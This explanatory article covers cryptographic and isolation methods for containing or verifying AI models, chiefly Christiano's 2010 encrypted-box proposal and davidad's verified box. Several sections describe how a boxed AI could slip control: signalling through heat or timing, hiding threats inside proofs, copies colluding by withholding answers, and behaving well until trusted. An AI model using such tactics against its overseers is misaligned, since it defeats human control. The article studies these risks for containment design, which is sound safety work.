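# Running AI systems under encryption to contain them or verify them

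## What encrypted computation hides and what a proof shows

Encrypted computation uses cryptography to let a machine run a program on data that the machine's operator cannot read. Proofs of computation, a related set of methods, let one party convince another that a program ran correctly without revealing the parts of the program that are private. Cryptographers developed these methods with uses such as cloud storage, auctions and pooled payroll records in mind. People who work on AI safety and governance have since proposed using them to contain a model that may be dangerous, by controlling what it can read and who can read what it writes. They have also proposed using them to verify claims about a model, so that a customer or regulator can check which model a company ran, or how it scored on a test, while the company keeps the model secret.

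### The parties and the model

Suppose a hospital, the user, wants an AI model to summarise patient records. An AI company, the developer, trained the model and treats it as a trade secret. The model runs on a cloud company's machines, and that company is the host. A regulator has sent an auditor to check that the model answering the hospital is the one that passed a safety test. The key holder, who can decrypt the encrypted data, is usually the user, but could be any of the others or a group whose members have to act together.

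The hospital wants to hide its records from the developer and the host. The developer wants to hide the model from nearly everyone, including the host, because anyone who copies it can run it. The auditor may want to hide the test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train on them. The hospital also wants to check that it is getting the model it pays for and not a cheaper one. In many commercial services the developer is also the host, so the company under inspection controls the machine that would produce the evidence. Unlike the other parties, the model is a program, and the worry is that its output may do harm whatever the people around it intend.

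To a cryptographer, a language model is a long calculation. Its weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set in training and stay fixed in use. The prompt is the text the user sends. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and combines those numbers with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, plus a few operations that are harder for cryptographic tools to handle. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, and the tokens it picks make up the output. The whole calculation can be written as y = f(x, w), where x is the prompt, w the weights, f the fixed procedure and y the output. If the software picks tokens at random, the random numbers count as part of x. The tools below either hide parts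 of this calculation from someone or show that the equation holds.

### Fully homomorphic encryption

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a machine has to decrypt the data before computing on it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) removes that step. The host computes on the encrypted data, called ciphertexts, and returns another ciphertext, which the key holder decrypts to get the answer. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos raised the possibility in 1978 but did not find a secure scheme. Gentry described the first one in 2009 in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*.

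"Fully" means that the host can compute any function on the encrypted data. Addition and multiplication are enough because they can imitate any logic circuit. For bits x and y, "x and y" is the product xy, and "not x" is 1 − x. In the hospital example, the hospital encrypts the prompt, and the host runs the model on it without learning the prompt or the summary. But the host can still read the weights, so the developer still has to worry that the cloud company will steal them. Gentry's plain-language account, *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, suggests encrypting the description of the program along with the data. But whoever holds the key to the data can then decrypt the program too, and if that is the hospital, it could steal the weights.

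According to the same account, a computation under FHE has to touch every input, even the irrelevant ones, a limitation that matters for any large program. An encrypted search that skipped half of the files would reveal that those files did not matter. For the same reason, the host cannot see when an answer is finished, so either the parties have to agree on its length beforehand or the user has to decrypt along the way and tell the host when to stop.

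### A toy sum under encryption

The mechanism is simple enough to do by hand. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Ko, 2025) gives the standard recipe. The scaled-down version here is insecure and serves only to show the arithmetic.

The modulus is 1000, which means that every result wraps round to a number between 0 and 999. The scale is 100, the secret key is 7, and the messages are single digits. To encrypt a digit m, the sender picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes

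b = 7 × a + 100 × m + e, wrapped round at 1000.

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). Suppose the hospital encrypts 2, drawing a = 31 and e = 3. Then b = 217 + 200 + 3 = 420, and the ciphertext is (31, 420). To encrypt 3, it draws a = 58 and e = −2, so b = 406 + 300 − 2 = 704, and the ciphertext is (58, 704).

The host, which does not know the key, adds the pairs position by position. The first numbers add up to 89 and the second to 1124, which wraps round to 124, so the host sends back (89, 124). To decrypt, the hospital subtracts 7 × 89 = 623 from 124 and gets −499, which wraps round to 501. It rounds this to the nearest multiple of 100, which is 500, and divides by the scale to get 5, the sum of 2 and 3, which the host computed without seeing any of the three numbers.

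This example is easy to break. Anyone who knows that (31, 420) encrypts a 2 can subtract 200 from 420 and divide the remaining 220 by 31, which gives about 7.1, so the key is 7. In a real scheme, both a and the key are long lists of numbers. Each ciphertext gives one equation in many unknowns, and the error makes that equation slightly wrong. The elimination method taught in school would recover the key from enough exact equations, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover it when the equations contain errors. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors (LWE), and the secrecy of modern FHE depends on it being hard.

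Many schemes use a variant, ring-LWE, which replaces the lists with polynomials. The added algebraic structure makes the scheme more efficient but also gives an attacker something to exploit. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a quantum attack on some versions of ring-LWE and the related module-LWE. An internal Claude model had found the attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers that saw the results early, wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the work does not improve attacks by conventional computers on any mainstream lattice system, or attacks by quantum computers on unstructured ones such as plain LWE. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that, against the US encryption standards built on module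 lattices, the attack would need a large quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations. Encrypted prompts are therefore in no present danger, but CIRG expects the attack to improve, and someone who records encrypted medical prompts today could keep them for decades. IBM Research's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes FHE as quantum-safe, and that description now needs qualifying for schemes that rely on the structured variants.

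### Noise, and how bootstrapping resets it

The hospital's decryption gave 501 instead of 500. The extra 1 is the sum of the two errors, 3 and −2, and cryptographers call it noise. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 100 removes the noise as long as it stays below half the scale, here 50. Above 50, the result rounds to the wrong multiple, and nothing in the ciphertext shows that the answer is wrong.

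Addition makes noise grow slowly, since errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Multiplication makes it grow much faster. If the host triples the encryption of 2, it gets (93, 260), which decrypts to 609. This is the right answer, 6, with a noise of 9. Two more triplings raise the noise to 81. The true product is now 54, and the toy scheme keeps only the last digit, 4. But the ciphertext decrypts to 481, which rounds to 5 instead of 4.

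Multiplying two ciphertexts together is harder than multiplying one by a number the host can see. *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* (2026) notes that in one widely used scheme, it takes more than operating on the ciphertexts position by position. The noise also compounds. In the scheme that *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* uses for illustration, two ciphertexts with ten bits of noise each produce one with roughly twenty. A language model performs many layers of multiplications in sequence, so a scheme that tolerates only a handful in a row cannot run one.

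Before 2009, noise limited how much computation every known scheme could do on encrypted data. Gentry removed this limit with a technique called bootstrapping. Decryption is itself a calculation, made up of multiplication, subtraction and rounding. The host already has the ciphertext and lacks only the key, so the key holder gives it the key encrypted under a second key. The host then runs the decryption calculation under encryption, which produces the same message encrypted under the second key. The rounding removes the old noise, but the calculation adds some of its own. If it adds less than the rounding removed, the host can do more computation before noise becomes a problem again, and it can repeat the process whenever it needs to. The host never sees the message, because the second layer of encryption goes on before the first comes off.

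In Gentry's analogy, a jeweller lets her workers handle gold only through the gloves of a locked box. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so she supplies a second box containing the key to the first. The worker puts the first box inside the second, opens it there with the fresh gloves and continues working. This works only if the worker can unlock a box and do a little more work on the gold in less than a minute. Similarly, the scheme must be able to evaluate its own decryption procedure and one more operation before the noise gets too large.

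Encrypting a key under itself and using it throughout is simpler than using a long chain of keys. No attack on this is known for most schemes, but it is usually hard to prove safe, so it adds a security assumption. In some schemes, such as the one that *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* builds on, a single bootstrapping both cleans the ciphertext and applies a chosen function to the message. This is useful for neural network operations other than addition and multiplication.

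### Multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties jointly compute a result from their private inputs without seeing each other's inputs. A protocol is secure if it reveals no more than if everyone had given their inputs to an honest outsider who returned only the answer. In many protocols, each party splits its input into secret shares, which reveal nothing until enough of them are combined, and the parties compute on the shares. In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used MPC to measure the city's gender pay gap from the salaries of 166,705 employees at 114 companies that would not release their raw data.

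The hospital could therefore have several hosts run the model together, with no machine holding the complete weights or records. Instead of trusting one key holder, as with FHE, the parties trust that too few hosts will collude to recover the secrets. Some protocols also assume that every party is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. Others withstand parties that cheat, but add overhead. Neither kind controls what the parties put in, so a developer could supply the weights of a cheaper model and then follow the protocol exactly. The output can also reveal private inputs. For example, two people who compute their average salary in perfect secrecy can each work out what the other earns.

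### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment partly solves the problem of a switched model. It is a short value that the developer publishes in advance and that fixes the weights without revealing them. A common construction adds a random string to the data and runs both through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) names the two properties a commitment needs. A commitment is hiding if the receiver learns nothing about the contents before the sender opens it, and binding if the sender cannot open it to two different contents. No scheme can guarantee both against opponents with unlimited computing power, so at least one always depends on some calculation being too hard to carry out.

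A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Vadhan uses a colouring puzzle to explain how this is possible. The prover has a network of points joined by lines and knows how to colour the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. She wants to prove that such a colouring exists without showing it. She shuffles the three colours at random, locks each point's colour in its own box and hands over the boxes. The verifier picks one line, the prover opens the boxes at its two ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. He has seen only two different colours in random order, which he could have produced himself. They then repeat the process with a new shuffle and new boxes.

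A prover with no valid colouring must have at least one line with matching ends. If the network has ten lines, each round has at least a one in ten chance of exposing her, and her chance of surviving a hundred rounds is below 1 in 37,000. The guarantee that a false statement will almost never pass is called soundness. On a computer, commitments replace the boxes. Computer scientists already knew how to turn any statement with a quickly checkable solution into a colouring puzzle of this kind, and Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson observed that a zero-knowledge proof for the puzzle therefore works for all such statements. In AI applications the statement is y = f(x, w), meaning that this prompt, put through this recipe with weights the verifier never sees, gives this output. Modern systems use other constructions, many of which pack the whole exchange into a single message that anyone can check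 later.

A useful proof shows that the output came from running the prompt through the weights in a previously published commitment. Proving only that some weights turn the prompt into the output shows almost nothing, since a prover free to choose the weights could produce almost any output. The proof does not show whether the committed weights are good. An auditor who wants to know that the hospital is using the tested model also needs evidence that the committed weights are the ones that were tested. The proof also does not protect the hospital's privacy, because in the basic arrangement the prover runs the model and reads the prompt, as an ordinary host would.

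### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that relies on the chip's design to keep data secret. The machine's owner is not meant to be able to read or alter its memory, even with full control of the operating system. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the code running inside, a process called remote attestation. The hospital would check that statement, then send its records encrypted so that only that code could decrypt them.

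The data are unencrypted inside the chip, so the program runs much as it would anywhere else. But everyone has to trust the manufacturer, and trust that the isolation holds against a host who owns the machine and can attach instruments to it. Information can leak through timing, heat or radiation, which engineers call side channels. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, point to a series of attacks that put the secrecy of Intel's version in doubt, while its attestation had mostly held up. That judgment needs revisiting with each new generation of chips and attacks.

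### Confidentiality, integrity and containment

Confidentiality, integrity and containment are separate properties, and a system can have any of them without the others, though discussions of these tools often confuse them. Confidentiality limits who can read the data, integrity means that the right computation ran, and containment limits what the program can affect.

FHE by itself provides confidentiality but not integrity, as the toy sum shows. The host should return (89, 124), which decrypts to 5. If it adds 100 to the second number, it returns (89, 224) instead. The hospital subtracts 623, gets 601 after wrapping round, and reads a 6. The noise is still 1, so the result looks valid. The host changed the answer without knowing the key or either of the original digits. It could also have run a smaller model or ignored the prompt. This weakness is common to FHE schemes, because the property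 that lets a host compute on ciphertexts also lets it tamper with them.

Tampering can also break confidentiality. Say the host knows that the key is a single digit, and adds 10 to the first number, returning (99, 124). With the key 7, this decrypts to 431 and the hospital reads a 4. With any key up to 5, it would still have read a 5. If the hospital complains that the sum is wrong, the host learns that the key is at least 6, and a few more altered answers will reveal it exactly. Viand and colleagues report practical attacks of this type, in which the server watches how the client reacts to bad ciphertexts, on all the major FHE schemes. They observe that nearly every FHE application assumes an honest-but-curious server. That assumption may be good enough between institutions that already trust each other, but it is weak for AI verification, where the host is often the party under suspicion.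 Their remedy is to combine FHE with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, so that the server must prove it ran the agreed computation on the ciphertexts. They also tested running FHE inside a TEE, which again requires trusting the chip maker.

Encryption affects containment only indirectly, by determining who can read the model's output and therefore who can act on it. Suppose the model's summary gives a wrong dose, or the hospital's software carries out commands that the model writes. FHE still delivers the harmful text intact to whoever decrypts it, and a zero-knowledge proof correctly shows that the committed model wrote it. A TEE's isolation keeps the host out but doesn't confine the program inside, which can send data over whatever connections someone has given it.

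In the table, the commitment shares a row with the zero-knowledge proof, since for a model with secret weights each needs the other.

| Tool | What it hides | From whom | What it proves | What its users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE | Prompt and output; also the weights, if the owner encrypts them | The host | Nothing | The hardness of LWE or ring-LWE, the key holder, and a host that follows the protocol |
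| MPC | Each party's input | The other parties | Nothing to outsiders; some protocols assure the participants of a correct result even if others cheat | That too few parties collude, and that the inputs are genuine |
| Zero-knowledge proof with a commitment | The weights, or whatever else the prover withholds | The verifier, but not the prover | That the committed weights gave this output for this prompt | The cryptographic assumptions, and that the commitment is to the right model |
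| TEE with attestation | Whatever is inside the protected area | The host | Which code is running | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to physical attack and side channels |

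## Christiano's 2010 proposal to run an untrusted AI under encryption

In 2010 Paul Christiano proposed using FHE to contain an AI that might be dangerous. FHE normally protects data from the machine that processes it, but Christiano wanted to use it to protect the machine, and everything outside it, from the program. His post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010), appeared on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. He called himself a cryptographer and not an AI researcher at the time, but later became a prominent researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

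Christiano imagines that someone has the design of an AI called Hal, which can improve itself until it far exceeds human ability. Nobody can show that Hal is safe, but Hal may be clever enough to design another AI that people can show to be safe. Christiano thinks it too optimistic to rely on running Hal on an isolated computer and letting nobody read its output until an automatic check has passed it. Every computer gives off heat and radiation, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do by controlling them.

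### The scheme step by step

The toy sum in the previous section used the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Christiano's scheme needs a public-key version of FHE, in which anyone can use a published key to encrypt data and compute on it, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. The scheme runs as follows.

1. The key holder creates both keys, gives the public key to the host and keeps the secret key somewhere else.
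2. The host encrypts Hal's code, the task, and whatever data about the world Hal may need.
3. The host runs the encrypted Hal for a fixed time. Hal's answer comes out encrypted too.
4. The host deletes Hal and keeps only the encrypted answer.
5. Still under encryption, the host tests whether the answer is the code of a certifiably safe AI. The result is one encrypted bit, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
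6. The key holder decrypts that bit. If it is 0, the experiment ends. If it is 1, the host runs the new AI under encryption, and the key holder decrypts the single message that it produces.

Christiano says the same procedure works for any problem whose answer a computer can check, not only the design of a safe AI. He considered this more modest use in the discussion below the post. For instance, the test could accept a short program that correctly predicts some physical data, and the operators would learn only whether Hal had found one.

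Several commenters doubted that a host could run a program without knowing what the program is, since FHE applies a known function to unknown data. Christiano replied that Hal's code would be the data, and the known function would be a fixed interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions in other programs. One commenter also cited a theorem of Barak and colleagues, which rules out a general method for hiding the workings of every program. That theorem concerns obfuscation, where anyone can run the hidden program and read its results. It does not apply to Christiano's scheme because the results stay encrypted.

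### The argument that Hal cannot affect the outside world

The security argument compares Hal with a harmless program, such as one that adds random numbers, padded to the same length and run for the same number of steps. Suppose running Hal had a detectable effect on the world that running the harmless program did not, such as a pattern in the machine's radio noise. An observer without the secret key could then tell which of the two programs the host had encrypted by running it and looking for the pattern. Secure encryption is supposed to make this impossible, so any such effect would be a way to break the encryption.

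In symbols, let E be any event outside the box, and let ε be the best advantage that any efficient observer can get in telling the two encrypted programs apart. Then

|P(E | Hal) − P(E | sum)| ≤ ε.

If the building has a one in a million chance of catching fire while the host adds up random numbers, the chance is at most one in a million plus ε while the host runs Hal. With well-chosen parameters, ε is far too small to matter. It is enough for the starting ciphertexts to look alike, because everything the host does afterwards is a public calculation on them. An observer could repeat that calculation, so the later ciphertexts reveal nothing new.

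An ordinary sandbox, which is a restricted area of a normal computer, fails if the hardware has a flaw that its designers missed. This guarantee would survive such a flaw, because the machine has only ciphertexts to leak. One commenter suggested that Hal might send Morse code by alternating pauses with long and short calculations. Christiano replied that an encrypted program has no way to pause. The host performs the same operations in the same order whatever Hal computes, which is also one reason the method is so slow. He guessed at the time that it would be a couple of billion times slower than normal. Another commenter asked what would happen if Hal knew the public key and tried out encryptions until it found some that looked like a signal. But encryption mixes in fresh random numbers that Hal never sees, so Hal cannot predict what its own ciphertexts look like.

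The argument's premises can fail. "Efficient observer" has to cover any physical process, and since physics is quantum mechanical, the encryption has to resist quantum computation. Christiano listed this among the ways he might be wrong. The argument also covers only running Hal. Someone must have had the unencrypted code first, and Christiano agreed that keeping such code around is probably dangerous. Today's models get their abilities from training, so a developer who wanted the full guarantee would have to train the model under encryption too.

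Because FHE is weak against tampering, an intruder or a faulty chip could change a fail into a pass. Hal cannot do this from inside, but the scheme depends on the host carrying out the steps correctly.

### Leakage where the key is used

The guarantee does not cover the machine that handles the secret key. Creating the key and decrypting with it are ordinary calculations on unencrypted data, and they leak information through side channels. Christiano worried that a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from detailed sensor data. The order of the steps reduces this risk, because the host deletes Hal before anyone decrypts the verdict. But the key holder creates the key before Hal runs, so the data about the world in step 2 must not include any recording of the key's creation.

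For the "exceptionally paranoid", Christiano suggested doing the key calculations on a quantum computer, which he thought could probably guarantee that nothing leaked. He also suggested shredding the key, so that an AI would have to interact with the pieces to recover it. Revealing the final message would then require a new cryptographic tool, which he did not have. He wanted a limited key that decrypts only answers that have passed the test. Without it, a key holder could decrypt a failed answer out of curiosity, which would defeat the scheme. In a later comment, he wrote that credible proposals had since appeared for a form of obfuscation that would suit the purpose better, though with even more computational overhead.

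Even the verdict bit can leak information about the key if the operators use the same key many times. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic constructions in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*. In one scheme, the bit indicating whether a ciphertext was acceptable also revealed whether the decryption noise was above or below a threshold. A similar leak let the cheating host in the toy example narrow down the key. Using a new key for every run would limit the damage.

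### Whether anyone could write the test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected to the test in step 5. The scheme is useful only if people can build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it built is safe, but still can't build a safe AI directly. He thought this combination was very unlikely. The proof techniques he had in mind would start from a fairly simple program written by people with good intentions, and preserve those intentions while the program rewrote itself. Checking a finished mind from an enemy would take much stronger techniques, and he expected anyone who had them to be able to build a safe AI without Hal's help.

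Christiano replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would only need to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. They would need a formal language that could express what "safe" means and in which a superhuman mind could find a proof. He conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem, since even stating the property formally is incredibly difficult. When another commenter argued that any quarantine was bound to miss something, he answered that the weak point was the test and not the quarantine.

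Work by AI systems in 2026 partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green observes that a computer can check an AI's proof in the proof language Lean, but that the proof's value depends on how the theorem is worded, which often takes a human expert to judge. Without a formal statement, checking a result can even take longer than finding it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher that an AI model found in a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Christiano therefore seems right about properties that people can define exactly, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies to safety, which nobody has yet defined that precisely.

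The test also has to be unusually strict. Rejecting a safe design does little harm, because the operators simply get nothing, but the test must not accept an unsafe one. A test that wrongly passed one unsafe program in a trillion would be excellent for programs drawn at random, but Hal can search for the exception and submit it. One commenter proposed running several independent tests, so that if Hal had an even chance of fooling each of two, it would fool both only a quarter of the time. This works only if the tests fail independently, and another commenter could not see how anyone would know that two tests were different enough.

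### How much choice each released bit gives the AI

In a follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010), Christiano considered how much information the AI's output can carry. He describes the AI as a genie in a bottle, with a filter that checks everything it says. If the operators ask for a proof of a theorem, the AI could choose among many valid proofs and send one that contains an encoded threat.

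If the operators release k bits, the AI can choose among as many as 2^k messages. One bit gives it two choices, ten bits give it 1,024, and a page of 1,000 characters at eight bits each gives it 2^8000, a number with more than 2,400 digits. If the operators release only messages that pass a test, and N messages would pass, the AI controls log₂ N bits and can also decline to answer. A question with only one acceptable answer, such as the prime factors of a number in increasing order, leaves it only the choice of whether to answer.

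The timing of a reply can also carry information. If a yes or a no can arrive at any second within ten minutes, there are 1,200 possible replies, which can carry a little over ten bits instead of one. Christiano therefore has the filter always report after exactly ten minutes. In the encrypted scheme, the fixed running time also prevents the AI from sending information through timing.

Operators can recover a whole proof by combining many one-bit verdicts. They ask whether the AI has a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the answer is yes. Then they ask whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0, and continue one bit at a time until they have the full text. This takes about two questions per bit. Christiano describes a faster method that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. Since 2^40 is about a trillion, about 40 questions can find the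 shortest possible length by repeatedly halving the range. The filter then adds random conditions, each of which rules out about half of the remaining proofs, and another 40 questions find how many conditions leave exactly one. The operators can release that proof whole, because no other message could have passed the filter.

If the AI answers yes whenever it can, it has no influence over which proof comes out. The filter checks each proof, so the AI cannot fake a yes, but it can give a false no by withholding a proof. If it withholds every proof that begins with 0, the search moves on to those that begin with 1, and with enough false answers the AI can choose the proof. Christiano planned to prevent this by using a new AI for each question, rewarding it for a yes and destroying it for a no. Commenters argued that the AIs might cooperate without communicating, each accepting its punishment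 so that a dangerous proof would come out at the end. He disputed this at first, then added a note to the post: "This scheme doesn't work at all." The limit of 2^k still holds because it does not depend on the AI's motives, but if the AI can withhold a yes on each of 80 questions, it may have up to 80 bits of influence.

Decrypted output can also be dangerous once people act on it. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. Even an answer that the AI had no part in choosing can do harm, as in Christiano's example of a world where almost all cures for cancer also kill everyone. An AI could also give useful and harmless answers until its operators trust it enough to ask for longer ones. In the original scheme, the verdict is only one bit, but a pass leads directly to a message from the new AI, and Hal chose which new AI to submit. The encryption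 does not limit what that message persuades people to do.

Christiano wrote in the follow-up that he did not think boxing an AI was a good idea. He studied it because people might be able to build a dangerous AI before a safe one, and because he thought working through the difficulties was good practice for designing safe systems. Years later he added under the first post that he still considered the cryptography sound, but no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

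### Lattice assumptions against a strong AI

Nobody has proved that the problems behind FHE are hard. A proof that FHE is secure would also prove that P is not equal to NP, which is still an open question, so confidence in the encryption comes mostly from the failure of many people to break it. A superintelligence might be able to break it, and some commenters in 2010 thought it would. AI systems have since started to find weaknesses in lattice cryptography, the family that includes LWE.

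The first prominent case was HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on it in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The person supervising the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly helped with project management. For HAWK-256, a small version, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The number of steps still grows exponentially with key size, so doubling the key size would restore the security, but it would also reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. HAWK's designers withdrew it (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*).

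HAWK depends on a different problem from FHE. A lattice is an infinite, repeating grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and one can describe the same grid with short, tidy directions or with long, scrambled ones. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Claude wrote and Green hosts on his site, explains that HAWK's secret key is a tidy description, while an attacker has only a scrambled one. Recovering the tidy one is called the lattice isomorphism problem. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's particular grid that makes the search faster. In LWE, the problem FHE depends on, random errors protect the secret even if the attacker knows the grid, and a symmetry of HAWK's grid does not remove those errors. Anthropic says that the attack does not affect lattice cryptography in general.

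The attack on HAWK is therefore only indirect evidence about FHE. Green finds it worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and only applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. He thinks too few people have worked on the problems behind public-key encryption, including lattice problems, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain, so there may be many left for AI systems to find.

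Anthropic's quantum attack on some versions of ring-LWE is much more relevant to FHE. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that ring-LWE and module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he too considers the attack impractical. He expects designers to fall back on plain LWE and accept its larger keys. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later addition in which Aaronson describes the attack's running time in terms of n, the size of the polynomials, and the lattice's other dimension, its rank. For a fixed rank, the running time is roughly n raised to a multiple of log n. It grows exponentially with a power of the rank.

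This is less comforting for FHE than for web encryption, because FHE schemes based on ring-LWE usually keep the rank low and make n large. As an illustration that leaves out the enormous constants, n^(log₂ n) is 2^64 when n is 256 and 2^256 when n is 65,536. The exponent grows fourfold, whereas it would grow 256-fold if the work required were exponential in n. Large polynomials therefore add much less protection against this attack than designers used to assume. However, CIRG regards other results in the same release as meaningful evidence that encryption based on unstructured lattices, such as plain LWE, will withstand quantum computers. Someone building Christiano's box today would have good reason to choose plain LWE even though it is less efficient.

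In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a result discussed at length on the weblog *Computational Complexity* (2026). The hypothesis was that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The cryptographer Nigel Smart had ChatGPT work out what the refutation means for lattices. The resulting note, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), applies a theorem from the new work to ring-LWE with secret keys made of zeros and ones. If the range of possible errors is narrow enough, the exponent of the attack's running time grows slightly more slowly than n, by a factor of about the square root of log n. This improvement in theory makes a difference only at astronomical sizes, and the note claims no practical attack.

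Hal could not escape by using any of these attacks itself. It runs on a conventional computer and never sees its own ciphertexts, so even if it worked out how to break LWE, it would have nothing to decrypt. People and machines outside do have the ciphertexts, and any of them that broke the encryption could read everything Hal had written, including messages meant for them. The lattice assumption therefore has to hold against every strong AI that obtains the stored ciphertexts, for as long as copies exist.

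Published results may also lag behind what AI companies know. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a report by the news site anoni.net, Anthropic and OpenAI said the agency was referring to separate weaknesses their researchers had found, not to the lattice papers. The site found no public record, as of 5 December, of anyone breaking a deployed encryption system.

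In practice, such a box may fail through a mistake in its design before anyone breaks the underlying mathematics. The AI agents that Olejnik and Naskrecki used broke eight published constructions, most of them based on lattices. These included a commitment scheme whose owner could open a commitment to any message, and an encryption scheme whose contents could be recovered from a single ciphertext. In every case the underlying hard problem remained unbroken, and the mistake was in what the designers had built on top of it. Christiano's box would be a much larger construction than any of these.

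### Verified isolation instead of encryption

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, thinks a box can contain an AI without encryption. *A list of core AI safety problems* (davidad, 2023) outlines his Safeguarded AI plan, in which a very capable AI stays in a box and produces only plans for limited tasks, with proofs that the plans meet a formal safety specification. The box is ordinary software that engineers have formally verified, meaning they have proved mathematically that it isolates whatever runs inside it. He cites HACMS, a US defence research programme on software for drones and other vehicles, as a demonstration that unhackable isolation is possible. Doing the same for AI computing systems would take a lot of engineering, but the AI would then run without the overhead of FHE.

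The AI's program also runs deterministically, so that fluctuations in the hardware cannot carry in information from outside. The operators penalise complicated plans, which, like counting the released bits, limits how much information the AI can smuggle out in a plan. They strictly control who can get near the machines, and the machines erase their memory if anyone breaks in. Davidad considers all this "roughly sufficient", but adds that if civilisation wanted extra safety, it could wait until cryptographic boxing becomes affordable.

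Davidad and Christiano differ mainly over the hardware. A proof about software assumes that the chip behaves as specified, and it does not cover heat or radio noise. Davidad accepts that anyone who worries about the AI sending signals through such effects would need something like homomorphic encryption. Christiano proposed encryption in 2010 because of those effects. Controlling access to the building makes it less likely that anyone is there to pick up a signal, but it does not give the kind of guarantee that the encryption argument does.

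Davidad's plan still needs a test, though an easier one than Christiano's. The specification has to rule out catastrophes during a limited task over a limited time, rather than define a friendly mind. He expects even that to take a lot of work, and one commenter doubted that anyone could formally specify a catastrophe in which AI-written persuasion drives people effectively insane. Davidad answered that the box would accept only proofs from the AI that a given plan satisfies the specification, and that people would settle all questions of value beforehand, with help from weaker AI systems. If the AI cannot find a proof, the plan stays in the box and the operators have wasted a run.

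## Whether an encrypted model still understands its inputs

Christiano's box keeps people outside from reading Hal's output, but Hal still processes its task and data as usual. By definition, a computation run under FHE gives the same result, once decrypted, as it would without encryption. Some later proposals are therefore wrong to assume that a model running under encryption cannot make sense of the world.

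Write Enc for encryption, Dec for decryption, and Eval for the host's procedure for computing on ciphertexts. An FHE scheme is correct if, for a function f and data x,

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x).

*SoK*, a survey of FHE schemes meant to withstand tampering, states this condition for every function that a scheme supports and allows only a negligible chance of failure. If f is a language model with its weights and x is a letter, the condition means that the decrypted reply is the one the model would have written without encryption. A model that would detect sarcasm in the letter without encryption therefore still detects it under encryption.

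The toy scheme from the first section shows this on a small model. Suppose a single artificial neuron scores how urgent a case is by computing 2 × pain + fever. The patient's pain is 2, which the hospital encrypted as (31, 420), and the fever is 3, encrypted as (58, 704). The host doubles the first pair, adds the second and gets (120, 544). The hospital subtracts 7 × 120 = 840 from 544, which wraps round to 704, and it reads this as 7. The neuron gave pain twice the weight of fever, as its designer intended, even though the host saw only scrambled numbers.

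The condition applies to every intermediate step as well as to the final answer. If the key holder decrypted the values halfway through the model, they would match those of an ordinary run, apart from small errors where a practical system approximates some operations. So the same processing happens under encryption when a model recognises a name or a threat. People disagree about whether language models understand anything, but encryption gives no reason to answer differently for an encrypted one. The host cannot read the inputs, but the model still processes them as usual. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "the computer".

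### An AI that handles ciphertexts without the key

An AI may be unable to read the data if it takes the place of the host. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to administer its payroll. The payroll office encrypts the salaries and keeps the key. The agent can see how many files there are, how long they are and whose names are on them, but not the salaries.

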